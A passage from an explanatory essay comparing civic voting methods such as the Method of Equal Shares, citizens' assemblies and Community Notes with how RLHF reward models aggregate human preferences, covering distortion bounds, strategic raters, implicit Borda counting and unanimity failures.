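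Two comparisons per person solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that they are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights in the population, because two answers from the same person show which preferences go together. Estimating the finer details takes more people, but not more questions per person. A single question can also be enough if it asks whether the person *strongly* prefers one answer, for almost any definition of "strongly".

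These results are encouraging, but they depend on strong assumptions. Benefits must be a weighted sum of features the developer already knows, and the developer must be able to produce a pair of answers that differ in any direction it chooses. In the main version of the model, people also always pick the answer that is better for them, and almost nobody is exactly indifferent. Ge and colleagues say that the results for several comparisons per person extend to noisy choices, such as those in the Bradley–Terry model.

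Halpern and colleagues state that single comparisons can't reliably identify the answer with the higher average benefit, even when there are only two answers. The result for a single comparison doesn't contradict this, because Ge and colleagues use other questions to learn about the same population. If the same weights determine what people want from a recipe and from tax advice, a developer can learn about one from the other. Without that assumption, single comparisons still can't reliably identify the answer with the higher average benefit.

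A developer can give each rater an anonymous number and ask for at least two comparisons, which is much easier than adopting a new voting rule. The data then shows which preferences came from the same person, as a ballot paper does automatically.

### How much benefit single comparisons can lose

Distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable benefit and what a rule delivers, puts a number on this loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for AI training without assuming that benefits follow from known features. They put each person's benefit from each answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and let every person choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

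P(a person prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (benefit of *a* − benefit of *b*)))

The parameter η describes how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but Halpern and colleagues use η, which avoids confusion with the β that developers pick when they train the policy.) If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

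(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

For large η, this is about half of η.

| η | Chance of picking the better answer when the gap is as large as possible | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable because their mistakes carry information about how much they care. People often pick the answer they like less when their preference is weak, but rarely when it is strong. If everybody always picked their favourite, weak and strong preferences would look identical.

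The proof uses a population in which a few people care a lot. In an example with η = 5, a minority of 9.2% get a benefit of 1 from answer *a* and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 90.8% get nothing from *a* and 0.04 from each of the others. The minority picks *a* 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 45% of the time, so *a* wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other. Yet the average benefit of *a* is 0.092, about two and a half times the 0.036 for each of the others. Since every pair is split 50–50, no rule can find *a* except by luck.

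This happens because the formula exaggerates weak preferences relative to strong ones. A benefit gap of 0.04 moves a person's choice probability about 5 percentage points away from 50%, while a gap of 1 moves it only 49 points, so the weak preference has about two and a half times the effect per unit of benefit.

In this example a second comparison would help. If people's choices are independent given their preferences, about 27% of them would pick *a* over two different answers in a row, compared with 25% for any other answer. A developer with several thousand people could detect that difference. But Gölz and colleagues show that many well-known rules would still not pick *a* if the example is adjusted slightly so that *a* narrowly loses to every other answer. The same lower bound then applies to any rule that never picks an answer that loses to all the others, however many comparisons each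 person makes. The Borda count, which standard RLHF follows in the ideal case, is one of these rules.

So more data would solve only part of the problem. To choose *a*, a developer would also have to let a few people's strong preference for it outweigh most people's slight dislike. Residents might not accept this in a city budget either.

The Borda count does worse than the lower bound. At η = 5, its distortion is between 2.53 and 6.4 if nothing limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. A method called Nash learning from human feedback attains the lower bound exactly. These limits don't depend on the number of possible answers. In the classic model of distortion, where people never make mistakes, the worst case keeps getting worse as options are added, so that model would be nearly useless when the number of possible answers is enormous.

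All of these figures describe the worst case, and typical losses could be much smaller. The city data partly test how much it matters to lose information about the strength of preferences. In four Polish cities, voters gave points to projects, and Faliszewski and colleagues converted these ballots into simple approvals by ignoring how many points each project got. With citywide lists, the Method of Equal Shares gave 78% to 87% of the money to the same projects as before, compared with only 39% to 42% under the usual rule of funding projects in order of votes.

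So the damage from missing information depends a lot on the rule. But even the original ballots limited everyone to the same number of points or the same fixed set of scores. They could show that a voter preferred a library to a park, but not that one voter cared about the library ten times as much as another, which is the kind of information the minority in the example would need to convey.

### Choosing residents by lot and hiring raters

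Collecting more comparisons also can't correct for asking the wrong people. Citizens' assemblies deal with this problem by combining a lottery with quotas. Organisers invite residents at random, but most decline, and those who accept are rarely a cross-section of the population. The organisers therefore draw the final members from the volunteers to meet quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education.

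Quotas make some volunteers more likely to get a seat than others. Suppose 80 out of 100 volunteers have a degree, but only half the population does. A panel of ten with five seats for graduates gives each graduate about a 6% chance of selection and each of the others 25%. When several quotas overlap, a poorly designed procedure could leave some volunteers with almost no chance. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published methods in 2021 designed to be fair to individual volunteers while still producing a representative panel. Baumeister and colleagues report that organisers have used this work to select several assemblies, and that the methods are available on a website called Panelot.

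A lottery with quotas doesn't require a closed list of options or a fixed budget, so AI developers could use one to recruit raters instead of going through online work platforms. This looks like one of the easier civic methods to apply to AI training, though it has a few complications.

If a panel of 100 people had to make a million comparisons, each person would have to make 10,000. At a minute per comparison, that would take about 170 hours, and very few people would agree to that if a stranger invited them. If each person gave one eight-hour day instead, the developer would need about 2,100 people. The panel therefore has to be much larger than a citizens' assembly or judge a much smaller set of answers.

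A representative panel can also produce unrepresentative data. Members of an assembly usually all consider the same question, but in RLHF different raters judge different prompts. A prompt about abortion might reach three raters who are all young men, even if the whole panel matches the population. Winterthur had a milder version of this problem during the home reading, when only about nine members rated each proposal, but everyone could look at the full list on the decision day. An AI developer has no equivalent stage, so it would need to control which raters see the prompts on which it expects groups to disagree.

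Quotas also correct only for the characteristics that organisers measure. Winterthur's volunteers may have been more interested in culture than other residents of the same age and education. People who volunteer to judge AI answers may also differ from the wider population in ways that organisers don't measure.

Weights can make up for some imbalances after the fact. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that a city could give voters from districts with low turnout larger starting budgets under the Method of Equal Shares, so that money is distributed according to the number of residents rather than voters. A developer could similarly give more weight to raters from groups that are scarce in its data. But if a group has only two raters, this mainly increases the influence of those two people.

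### How much one rater can change

One honest participant has little influence over a large process. In Winterthur, each member's budget was about 1.4% of the total. In standard RLHF, a rater's influence depends on their share of the comparisons and is tiny if thousands of people contribute equally. But a participant may misreport their preferences to get a better result. Social choice researchers call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

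Dai and Fleisig think strategic answers are a less pressing concern when there are very many options and the result is a scoring function rather than a single winner. Presumably this is because a rater who wants to promote a particular answer may never see it, and can't easily predict how judging one pair will affect the scores of other answers. Their argument is about the number of options, so it doesn't show that having many raters makes strategic behaviour harmless. They do cite a 2023 result by Hardt and colleagues in which about 10% of participants had to coordinate to change a learned model substantially, but that model only sorted things into two classes.

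Coordination is a problem in city votes. According to Baumeister and colleagues, some cities adopted the Method of Equal Shares because funding projects in order of votes caused problems, such as allowing a well-organised group to capture a large part of the budget. The method gives each voter an equal share of the budget, which limits what such a group can take.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single strategic rater can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad, a much more alarming conclusion than Dai and Fleisig's. They study methods that estimate a separate reward function for each rater and pick the answer with the highest total benefit. One of their examples needs only two raters and two answers.

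| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true benefit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's true benefit | 0.5 | 0 |
| What rater 1 claims | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, *a* wins by 1 to 0.75. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike a feature of *a* that only rater 2 likes, *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. This leaves rater 1 better off and rater 2 with nothing.

The worst case is similar but larger. Suppose 100 raters each care slightly about accuracy, and another rater wants answers to mention a certain cause. One answer is accurate. Another mentions the cause briefly but is full of semicolons and otherwise useless. Nobody cares about semicolons, but the strategic rater pretends to care about them 100 times as much as any other rater cares about accuracy. This is just enough to outweigh the other 100 raters, so the useless answer wins.

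A rater can make this claim through ordinary comparisons. The model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistent the choices are, so the rater only has to pick the answer with more semicolons every time. The other raters have mild preferences and choose less consistently, so they seem to care less.

This is a proof about one method, called Pessimistic Social Welfare, under worst-case preferences. It assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the method has plenty of data from each rater. Most importantly, it lets one rater express a preference 100 times as strong as anyone else's. Civic processes often rule this out. In Winterthur, for example, every member had 20 personal points and could not claim more. If the developer scaled each rater's weights to the same overall size, the trick with the semicolons would fail against 100 sincere raters, but the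 example with two raters would still work, by about 0.53 to 0.50. A cap on strength therefore limits the damage a strategic rater can do but doesn't remove the reason to lie.

Standard RLHF pools all the comparisons instead of estimating a reward function for each rater, and this also limits the damage. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers. If 99 choose at random and one always picks the answer with more semicolons, that answer's expected win rate is 50.5%, which gives it a reward advantage of only 0.02. If only three raters compare the answers and two of them choose at random, the expected win rate rises to 67% and the advantage to about 0.7. Dai and Fleisig's observation that only a few people judge each answer therefore weakens their own reassurance. One rater can have a lot of influence on rare topics even when the dataset is huge.

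Neither paper shows how often raters behave strategically. Residents have an obvious reason to vote strategically when their own project is on the ballot. Hired raters may care more about finishing the job, but a rater with strong political views could still try to influence a model that millions of people will use.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any completely strategyproof method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic voting result that any strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners must always follow one person's preferences. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total benefit of 99, but a rule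 that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, for a total of about 1.

One proposed compromise uses the median of the raters' weights on each feature instead of the average. If four raters put no weight on semicolons and a fifth claims a weight of 100, the average is 20 but the median is zero. Under further assumptions, including that the policy can adjust each feature independently, raters then have little to gain from lying. But the median also ignores sincere strong preferences, so it would not help the 9.2% who cared so much about answer *a*.

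The guarantee for this method also shows why the two counts are not interchangeable. One part of the possible loss shrinks only as the number of raters grows, so asking the same few people for more comparisons does not reduce it. Another part shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons but grows as raters are added. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this second part the same size.

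## Published voting rules and learned reward models

In a participatory budget, a published rule turns the ballots into a list of winning projects. In RLHF, developers combine raters' preferences by fitting a reward model, and they rarely describe this step as a voting rule. The difference matters most to the people who lose, because they can use a published rule to find out why they lost.

### Equal Shares by hand

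Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six of them support projects A and B, which cost 50 each, and the other four support project C, which costs 40. If the city funds the projects with the most votes first, A and B use up the budget and the four supporters of C get nothing. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind, 2025) points out that under this rule, 51% of the voters can control the whole budget if they agree on enough projects.

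The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter 10 instead. The supporters of a project split its cost equally, except that a voter who can't afford a full share pays whatever they have left. The method funds one project at a time and always picks the one with the lowest full share. (Another version treats expensive projects as more valuable, but the result here is the same.)

Each supporter would pay 8.33 for A or B, or 10 for C. A and B are tied, so suppose the tie-break picks A. Its six supporters then have 1.67 left each, or 10 in total, which is far too little for B. The other four voters still have 10 each, exactly enough for C.

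| | Budget | Paid for A | Paid for C | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six supporters of A and B | 10 | 8.33 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Each of the four supporters of C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A and C win, so every voter gets a project they support. Researchers have proved that the method always protects groups like the four supporters of C. If 40% of the voters all support the same set of projects, and the set costs no more than 40% of the budget, then at least one of those voters must support as many winning projects as the set contains. C costs exactly 40% of the budget, so the guarantee covers its supporters. The other six voters make up 60%, which entitles them to A or B but not both.

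The example leaves 10 unspent, and real votes can leave much more. Faliszewski and colleagues applied the method to past ballots from Polish cities and found that it would have spent only 50% of the money on average when each district voted separately, and 32% when they pooled all the projects in a city. Cities therefore add a completion step. The usual one is to rerun the method with slightly more pretend money for every voter each time, until no further project fits or the winners would cost more than the real budget. This raised spending to 88% with separate districts and 98% with pooled projects.

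The completion step can decide which projects win, so a city that publishes only the main rule leaves out something voters need to know. In one real vote that Kraiczy and colleagues examined, the step stopped with less than 15% of the budget spent because the next increase would have selected an asphalt project that cost too much. A larger increase would have selected gravel instead of asphalt and spent 60% of the budget.

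### Aarau and the loss of popular projects

The Swiss city of Aarau used the Method of Equal Shares to choose among 33 proposed projects. The method selected 17, while funding projects in order of votes would have selected only seven, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024). The 17 did not include the third most popular project.

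Maharjan and colleagues found the same pattern beyond Aarau. They applied both rules to 811 past votes, and Equal Shares often dropped one of the four most popular projects, which tend to be expensive. They also studied 345 votes in which the projects had topic labels. Under Equal Shares, the share of spending fell on average by about 7 percentage points for public space and about 5 points for public transport and roads. Welfare, culture and education did better. However, most of these cities had asked for proposals and votes under the old rule, and residents might have proposed cheaper projects if they had known that Equal Shares would be used. In Aarau and Wieliczka, which planned their votes around the method, some of these losses were smaller.

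The critics are right that the method can reject a project with more votes than some winners. In the example above, B has six votes and loses to C, which has four. This follows from protecting the minority, since B's supporters have already spent most of their money on A. If a city thinks a tram line matters more than ten small projects, it should probably pay for the tram line some other way.

### What a voter can check

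A disappointed supporter of B can see from the payments that B's six supporters had only 10 left and B cost 50. Kraiczy and colleagues list three conditions for such payments: nobody pays more than their share of the budget, the payments for each winning project add up to its cost, and nobody pays for a project they didn't support. If a completion step is used, the share in the first condition is the larger, hypothetical one.

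Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that the city followed the rule, because it could have funded C alone and still met all three. A stricter test also requires that the supporters of a losing project not have enough money left to pay for it. This rules out funding C alone, because A's supporters would still have 60. But funding B and C together would pass even this test, so a voter who wants to be certain has to rerun the count with the published tie-break.

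Anyone can do this if the city publishes the ballots. Along with their library of voting data, Faliszewski and colleagues released free software that applies several rules to a file of ballots, and a website where people can upload a file and compare the results. Voters can use these to find out which projects would have won under a different rule. The method produces payments that a city can publish, as Winterthur did with its voting receipts, but it doesn't require a city to publish them or the ballots.

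### The Borda count inside a reward model

Reward models also follow a voting rule, the Borda count, under conditions that Halpern and colleagues state exactly. For a given prompt, an answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer drawn at random from those the raters compare. The reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if three conditions hold: the developer knows exactly what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer, the developer can give every answer any score regardless of the others' scores, and training reaches a best fit with finite scores.

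The proof is short. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the scores predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. It stops when the two rates match on average for every answer:

Borda score of *a* = average over answers *z* of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(*a*) − r(*z*))))

The right-hand side gets larger as r(*a*) gets larger. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

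Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother, and raters compare four answers. One is a blunt "No", another is a cautious "Only as much as you can afford to lose", and the other two are vaguer. Among the raters, 55% rank the blunt answer first, the cautious one second and the vague ones last. The other 45% rank the cautious answer first, then the vague ones, and the blunt one last.

| | Share preferring it to the other three answers | Borda score | Majority contests won |
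|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 55%, 55%, 55% | 0.55 | 3 |
| Cautious answer | 45%, 100%, 100% | 0.82 | 2 |

The reward model gives the cautious answer the higher score, although 55% of raters prefer the blunt one. The same averaging let a paraphrase change the order of two answers, but here none of the four answers is a paraphrase of another. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. The usual criticism is that the method rewards blandness.

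A compromise may well be the right choice for a model that has to serve everybody. But a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model may not know that they have chosen a compromise, and a small change in how they prepare the data can reverse that choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the individual votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training, on the theory that minority votes are noise. This changes the voting rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The blunt answer wins all three of its contests, so it now comes first.

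### How a reward model can overrule every rater

In the ideal case, a reward model scores one answer above another whenever every rater prefers it. The preferred answer also does at least as well against any third answer, so its Borda score is higher. But a real reward model can't store a separate score for every possible text, and instead computes all scores from one shared set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can give an answer a higher score than one that every rater prefers.

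A simple kind of reward model gives each feature of an answer a weight and adds up the results. Developers can build one by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it. To see what goes wrong, suppose that answers differ only in detail and clarity. Two-thirds of raters value the two equally, and the other third just want less detail.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to two-thirds of raters | Value to one-third |
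|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c′* | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The answer *c′* is a light edit of *c* that makes it slightly shorter and clearer, so everyone prefers it to *c*. The reward model gets this wrong for the following reasons:

1. Two-thirds of raters prefer *a* to *b*, two-thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two-thirds prefer *a* to *c*. The scores that fit these three results best put *a* about 0.47 above *b*, and *b* about 0.47 above *c*.
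2. *a* and *b* differ only by one unit of detail. The model therefore learns that a unit of detail is worth 0.47.
3. *b* has one more unit of detail than *c* and also one more unit of clarity, but it is still only 0.47 better. The detail already accounts for all of this, so clarity gets a weight of zero.
4. *c′* has slightly less detail than *c*, and its extra clarity counts for nothing. The model therefore gives it a lower score.

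The full proof has to include the comparisons with *c′* as well. Ge and colleagues do this by adding near-copies of *a* and *b* too, so that the six answers keep roughly the same balance. If those copies have 0.01 less detail than the originals, the fitted weights are about 0.46 for detail and 0.02 for clarity, and *c′* still scores about 0.004 below *c*. (One set of weights in the published proof is wrong, but correcting it doesn't affect the theorem.)

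A gap of 0.004 would make almost no difference to the trained policy, but the error can be larger if raters compare some answers much more often than others. Suppose they compare each pair among *a*, *b* and *c* a thousand times, but compare *c* with a bolder edit only ten times. The edit has one unit less detail and two units more clarity, and raters favour it in all ten comparisons. The fitted model still predicts that only about 46% of raters would choose it.

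These examples depend on disagreement between the raters. If they all agreed, training could keep increasing both weights until every pair was in the right order. When raters are split two to one, it can't, because large gaps between rewards would predict near-unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this limit to a budget. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different answers, have the most influence on how training sets the weights within that limit.

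The theorem covers many training formulas besides Bradley–Terry, and it holds even if the developer has every rater's complete ranking. Ge and colleagues also prove that, with this kind of reward model, any rule based only on which answer the majority prefers can contradict a preference that every rater shares.

### Whether a larger model would help

Most reward models are much more flexible than a weighted sum, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem remains for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the network's parameters have a suitable upper limit. Their examples need more answers as the model gets more flexible. They use 8 answers for a polynomial of degree 2 and would use 112 for degree 10.

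Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result also applies to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but they haven't proved it. The examples also don't show how often the failure happens, because Hollender and Kraiczy place each answer deliberately and real data might rarely look like this.

Unanimity is also rare in a large group of raters, which may limit the result's practical importance. Halpern and colleagues respond that a rule that ignores unanimous agreement ignores the clearest signal it could get, and that every standard voting rule respects such agreement. The result may matter more when a few written principles replace the raters. An answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

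Better data could solve the problem in some cases. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted-sum model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and training treats all differences between answers as equally large. Rescaling the differences is fairly easy, but covering every direction may require new comparisons. Even when both conditions are met, the model can fail to follow the majority.

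### What raters mean by "better"

The result of a voting rule is only as meaningful as the ballots. A resident who votes for a park is expressing a wish for it, but a rater who marks an answer as better may not be expressing a personal preference. Hollender and Kraiczy write that Anthropic had raters judge answers against the explicit principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness instead of asking for their unguided preferences.

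Suppose the instructions tell raters to prefer answers that send people with chest pain to a doctor over answers that suggest a diagnosis. A rater who would personally want the diagnosis should still choose the answer that recommends a doctor. If 95% of raters choose that answer, this shows that the instructions are clear and the raters are following them. It can't be read as 95% public support for a model that behaves this way, because whoever wrote the instructions made that decision.

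Whether disagreement among raters reflects mistakes or a real conflict depends partly on their instructions. If the instructions are clear, the minority has probably made a mistake, and it makes sense to accept the majority's verdict. A developer can even retrain or dismiss a rater who keeps making mistakes, but a city can't disqualify residents for how they vote.

A single comparison often reflects both the company's instructions and the rater's own values. The instructions may ask for the more helpful answer, but raters have to decide for themselves whether a blunt answer or a gentle one is more helpful. The Winterthur committee had a similar confusion in 2024, but its organisers could ask the members and redesign the ballot. Someone who has only a file of comparisons needs the instructions to know what the raters were voting on, so publishing the aggregation rule without them would explain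 very little.

### Putting an explicit voting rule into RLHF

Conitzer and colleagues propose using a published rule to merge the rankings of a jury of raters, which would make part of the process as open as a city vote. Anyone with the jury's rankings could check the merged ranking, and the developer would have to choose openly between a rule that puts the cautious answer about the brother first and one that puts the blunt answer first.

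Juries take a lot of raters' time for each prompt. Five people who rank four answers provide 30 comparisons, all about one prompt, while the same number of separate comparisons could cover 30 prompts. More importantly, the published rule determines only the merged ranking. The reward model still has to learn that ranking with its shared parameters, and it may be unable to. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can rank these in ascending or descending order, but it can't put the middle one first, even if the jury does.

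Ge and colleagues avoid this by choosing only among rankings that the reward model can produce. Their method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks, from the answers that some setting of the weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, the one that beats the most other answers by majority. A developer would have to estimate from samples which preferences are unanimous and which answer the majority prefers in each pair. The method also assumes that a weighted sum can reproduce each rater's ranking. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical tool and don't claim that it trains better models.

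Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a correction to the score of each answer in the data. With large enough corrections, the scores can match every unanimous preference, and every majority preference too unless the majorities form a cycle. But an answer outside the data has no correction, so its score is the weighted sum alone, which can still violate some of those preferences. On a real dataset that recorded who made each judgment, their weighted sum had about 16% fewer violations than one fitted in the standard way.

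Researchers can also change the training formula itself. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes formulas meant to reproduce two other voting rules, Copeland and Kemeny. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with as few of the raters' comparisons as possible. Under the standard formula, the penalty for putting two answers in the wrong order is about 1.3 if their scores differ by 1, and about 5 if they differ by 5. The Kemeny version can be set so that both penalties are almost exactly 1, which brings training close to counting disagreements.

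This would be easy to add to existing training software, but the evidence so far is thin. An and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial preferences over five to nine options and scored each option independently, without the shared parameters that cause reward models to contradict unanimous preferences. In their summary table, they list the Kemeny rule as respecting unanimity even when the reward model is a weighted sum, but Ge and colleagues found that it does not always do so. An and colleagues also make no claims about whether training would find the best scores.

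At its sharpest settings, the Copeland version adds one point to its total for each comparison the model gets wrong and subtracts one for each it gets right. Apart from a small penalty on large gaps, minimising this total means minimising the number of disagreements, which is the Kemeny rule again. The tests couldn't easily reveal this, because both rules pick the same winner whenever one option beats all the others. The proof for the Copeland version counts wins according to the model's own scores, not among the raters. A developer who relied on it to announce that it used the Copeland rule could therefore be wrong.

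### Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, shows that a learned rule can be public. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if a computer model gives it a high enough score. The company publishes the scoring code and the ratings, with pseudonyms in place of the volunteers' names.

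In its basic form, the model predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates the raters' viewpoints, like all the other terms on the right-hand side, only from the ratings. The viewpoint term accounts for support that comes from only one side, and the remaining support counts as the note's helpfulness.

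Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All 80 rate one note helpful, and none of the 20 do. Another note is rated helpful by 70% of each group. The one-sided note wins a simple vote count by 80% to 70%. If all raters are equally generous and we ignore the penalties that keep the numbers small, the model gives the one-sided note a shared level of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5, which predicts a rating of 1 from the larger group and 0 from the smaller. The second note gets a viewpoint of zero and a shared level of 0.7, so it ranks higher.

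This is as much a political choice as giving each voter an equal budget. People can argue about it because X has published it, and they can rerun the code on the ratings to check whether a note got the right score. They need a computer to do the calculation, but they would also need one to count a large city's ballots under Equal Shares.

### Secrecy and learning

The example of Community Notes suggests that secrecy explains much of the difference between a city vote and a reward model. A developer could publish its instructions to raters, their comparisons labelled with an anonymous number for each rater, the training code and the reward model. Outsiders could then look for every pair of answers that the model ranks in the opposite order from all the raters, much as Nasipuri and colleagues did. They could also refit the model with a different formula and see which answers move up, as people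 already do with the ballots from Polish cities.

Publication is risky because a long list of one person's judgments might reveal who they are, competitors could copy the data, and people who know the formula can try to exploit it. X accepts some of these risks, but its raters are volunteers who know that their ratings will be public.

The rest of the gap exists because reward models are learned. The guarantee for C's four supporters follows from the definition of Equal Shares and holds whatever projects are on the ballot. A reward model may break the guarantees of the rule its developer meant to use, even if everything about the model is public. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) list auditing learned rules among the field's unsolved problems and warn that a property that training only encourages can fail without anyone noticing.

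Community Notes avoids part of this difficulty because it scores each note based on ratings of that note. Its formula can't be used to predict how helpful a note will be before anyone has rated it. A reward model has to make this kind of prediction for nearly every answer it scores, so no one can check those scores by recounting votes.

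## Applying judgments to cases nobody voted on

The Winterthur committee's vote settled only the projects on its list. If someone had proposed another project the next day, the organisers would not have used the old ballots to predict whether the members would like it. A reward model constantly has to predict how people would judge responses they never rated.

### New answers, new prompts and new people

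Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must generalize in three directions: from the answers raters saw to new answers, from the developer's prompts to new prompts, and from the raters to everyone else. It can fail in any one while doing well in the other two.

Suppose the answers in the data are 50 to 300 words long, and raters usually prefer the longer one because it contains more useful information. The reward model could learn that every extra 100 words is worth one point. It would then score a rambling 1,500-word answer 12 points above a 300-word one and predict that practically every rater would prefer it, although no rater has read anything that long. Dai and Fleisig mention a preference for long or flattering text as a known bias in real comparisons. Training makes such errors worse because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly. In the idealised formula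 for the trained policy, with β at 10, an undeserved lead of 0.5 points multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival by about 150.

A reward model can misjudge answers to new prompts even if the answers look familiar. Suppose most of the developer's prompts ask for well-known facts, such as capital cities, and 90% of raters prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. This corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. If the reward model attributes that gap to confidence in general, it will also favour a confident diagnosis when a user describes an ambiguous symptom. The same raters, if asked, might have preferred the hedged diagnosis by four to one.

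An answer that most raters prefer may not be the one most users prefer. Suppose nine out of ten raters live in country A, where 75% of people prefer a certain answer about caring for elderly parents, and the rest live in country B, where only 20% do. About 70% of the raters would prefer that answer. If the users are split evenly between the two countries, fewer than half of them would prefer it.

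City votes also have to generalize to new people, because they bind residents who didn't vote. Lotteries and quotas can help with this by making a panel more representative, but they don't help a reward model generalize to new kinds of cases. If the panel sees only short answers about capital cities, the reward model gets no better information about long answers or ambiguous symptoms, even if the panel is perfectly representative. Cities handle new projects by holding another vote. Developers can collect more comparisons, but users will keep asking things that no rater has judged.

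### Unanimity for answers nobody has seen

Dai and Fleisig divide a reward model's job into combining people's preferences and extending them to new cases. They argue that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on the second task, which makes sense only if raters don't really disagree. The usual conditions on voting rules, by contrast, cover only the options on the ballot and the people who voted, so a reward model could satisfy all of them on its training data and still go wrong in every other case.

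To restate unanimity for RLHF, Dai and Fleisig also treat a person's benefit as a weighted sum of features, θᵢ · *a*, where *a* lists the features of a prompt and its answer and θᵢ lists the weights of person *i*. A reward model *f* is unanimous with margin ε if the following holds for every pair *a* and *a′*:

if θᵢ · (*a* − *a′*) > ε for every person *i* in the population, then *f*(*a*) − *f*(*a′*) > ε

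The population includes people who never rated anything, and *a* and *a′* may be texts that nobody has written yet. The margin lets a developer ignore preferences that everyone shares but hardly anyone cares about.

A reward model can fail this test without contradicting a single rater. Suppose some users want detailed answers and put a weight of 1 on detail, while others want short answers and put a weight of −1 on it. Both groups put a weight of 1 on clarity. If all the answers in the data are equally clear, the comparisons contain no information about clarity, and the usual penalty on large weights sets its weight in the model to zero. When two new answers are equally detailed but one is clearer by one unit, everybody prefers the clearer one by 1, yet the model gives both the same score. Reward models can also violate unanimity because their shared parameters have to fit conflicting comparisons,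 but the cause in this example is that the data has no comparison between answers that differ in clarity.

Developers can only test the condition on samples of users. Even if 100 randomly chosen users all prefer the same answer, as many as 3% of all users could still disagree, because a sample of that size would miss such a minority about 5% of the time.

Dai and Fleisig's version of another condition, Condorcet consistency, is more questionable. In an election, the condition requires a rule to choose any option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Their version instead requires the scores of *a* and *a′* to differ by more than ε whenever people's average benefit from *a* exceeds their average benefit from *a′* by more than ε. They say that this captures the idea of majority preference, but the average and the majority can favour different options. If 60% of people prefer *a* by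 0.1 and 40% prefer *a′* by 1, the average favours *a′* by 0.34. It may be right to side with people who care more, but that is a different principle from majority rule.

### A guarantee from a sample of people and issues

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats combining preferences and extending them to issues nobody voted on as one problem. It considers a population with preferences on too many issues to ask everyone about all of them. The available data is a random sample of pairs, each consisting of an issue and one random person's preference on it. More important issues are more likely to be selected. In AI training, an issue would be a prompt with two possible answers, and the sample would be the dataset of comparisons.

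The next step is to choose a policy from a set of candidates. A policy makes a decision on every issue, including the ones outside the sample. Suppose one policy agrees with 72% of the sampled judgments. Qiu's theorem for yes-or-no issues limits how far this can be from its agreement with the whole population on all issues. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the two figures differ by no more than ε for every candidate policy, provided the sample contains at least this many pairs:

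(*c* / ε²) × *V* × (log *V* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

With ε at 0.03, the policy's true agreement would be between 69% and 75%. Halving ε takes slightly more than four times as many pairs. The theorem doesn't specify the constant *c*. *V* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the candidates are, defined as the largest number of issues on which they include every possible combination of decisions. Flexibility matters because if the candidates include all 1,024 ways to decide ten yes-or-no issues, one will match any set of decisions on those ten perfectly, even if it does no better than a coin toss on the rest.

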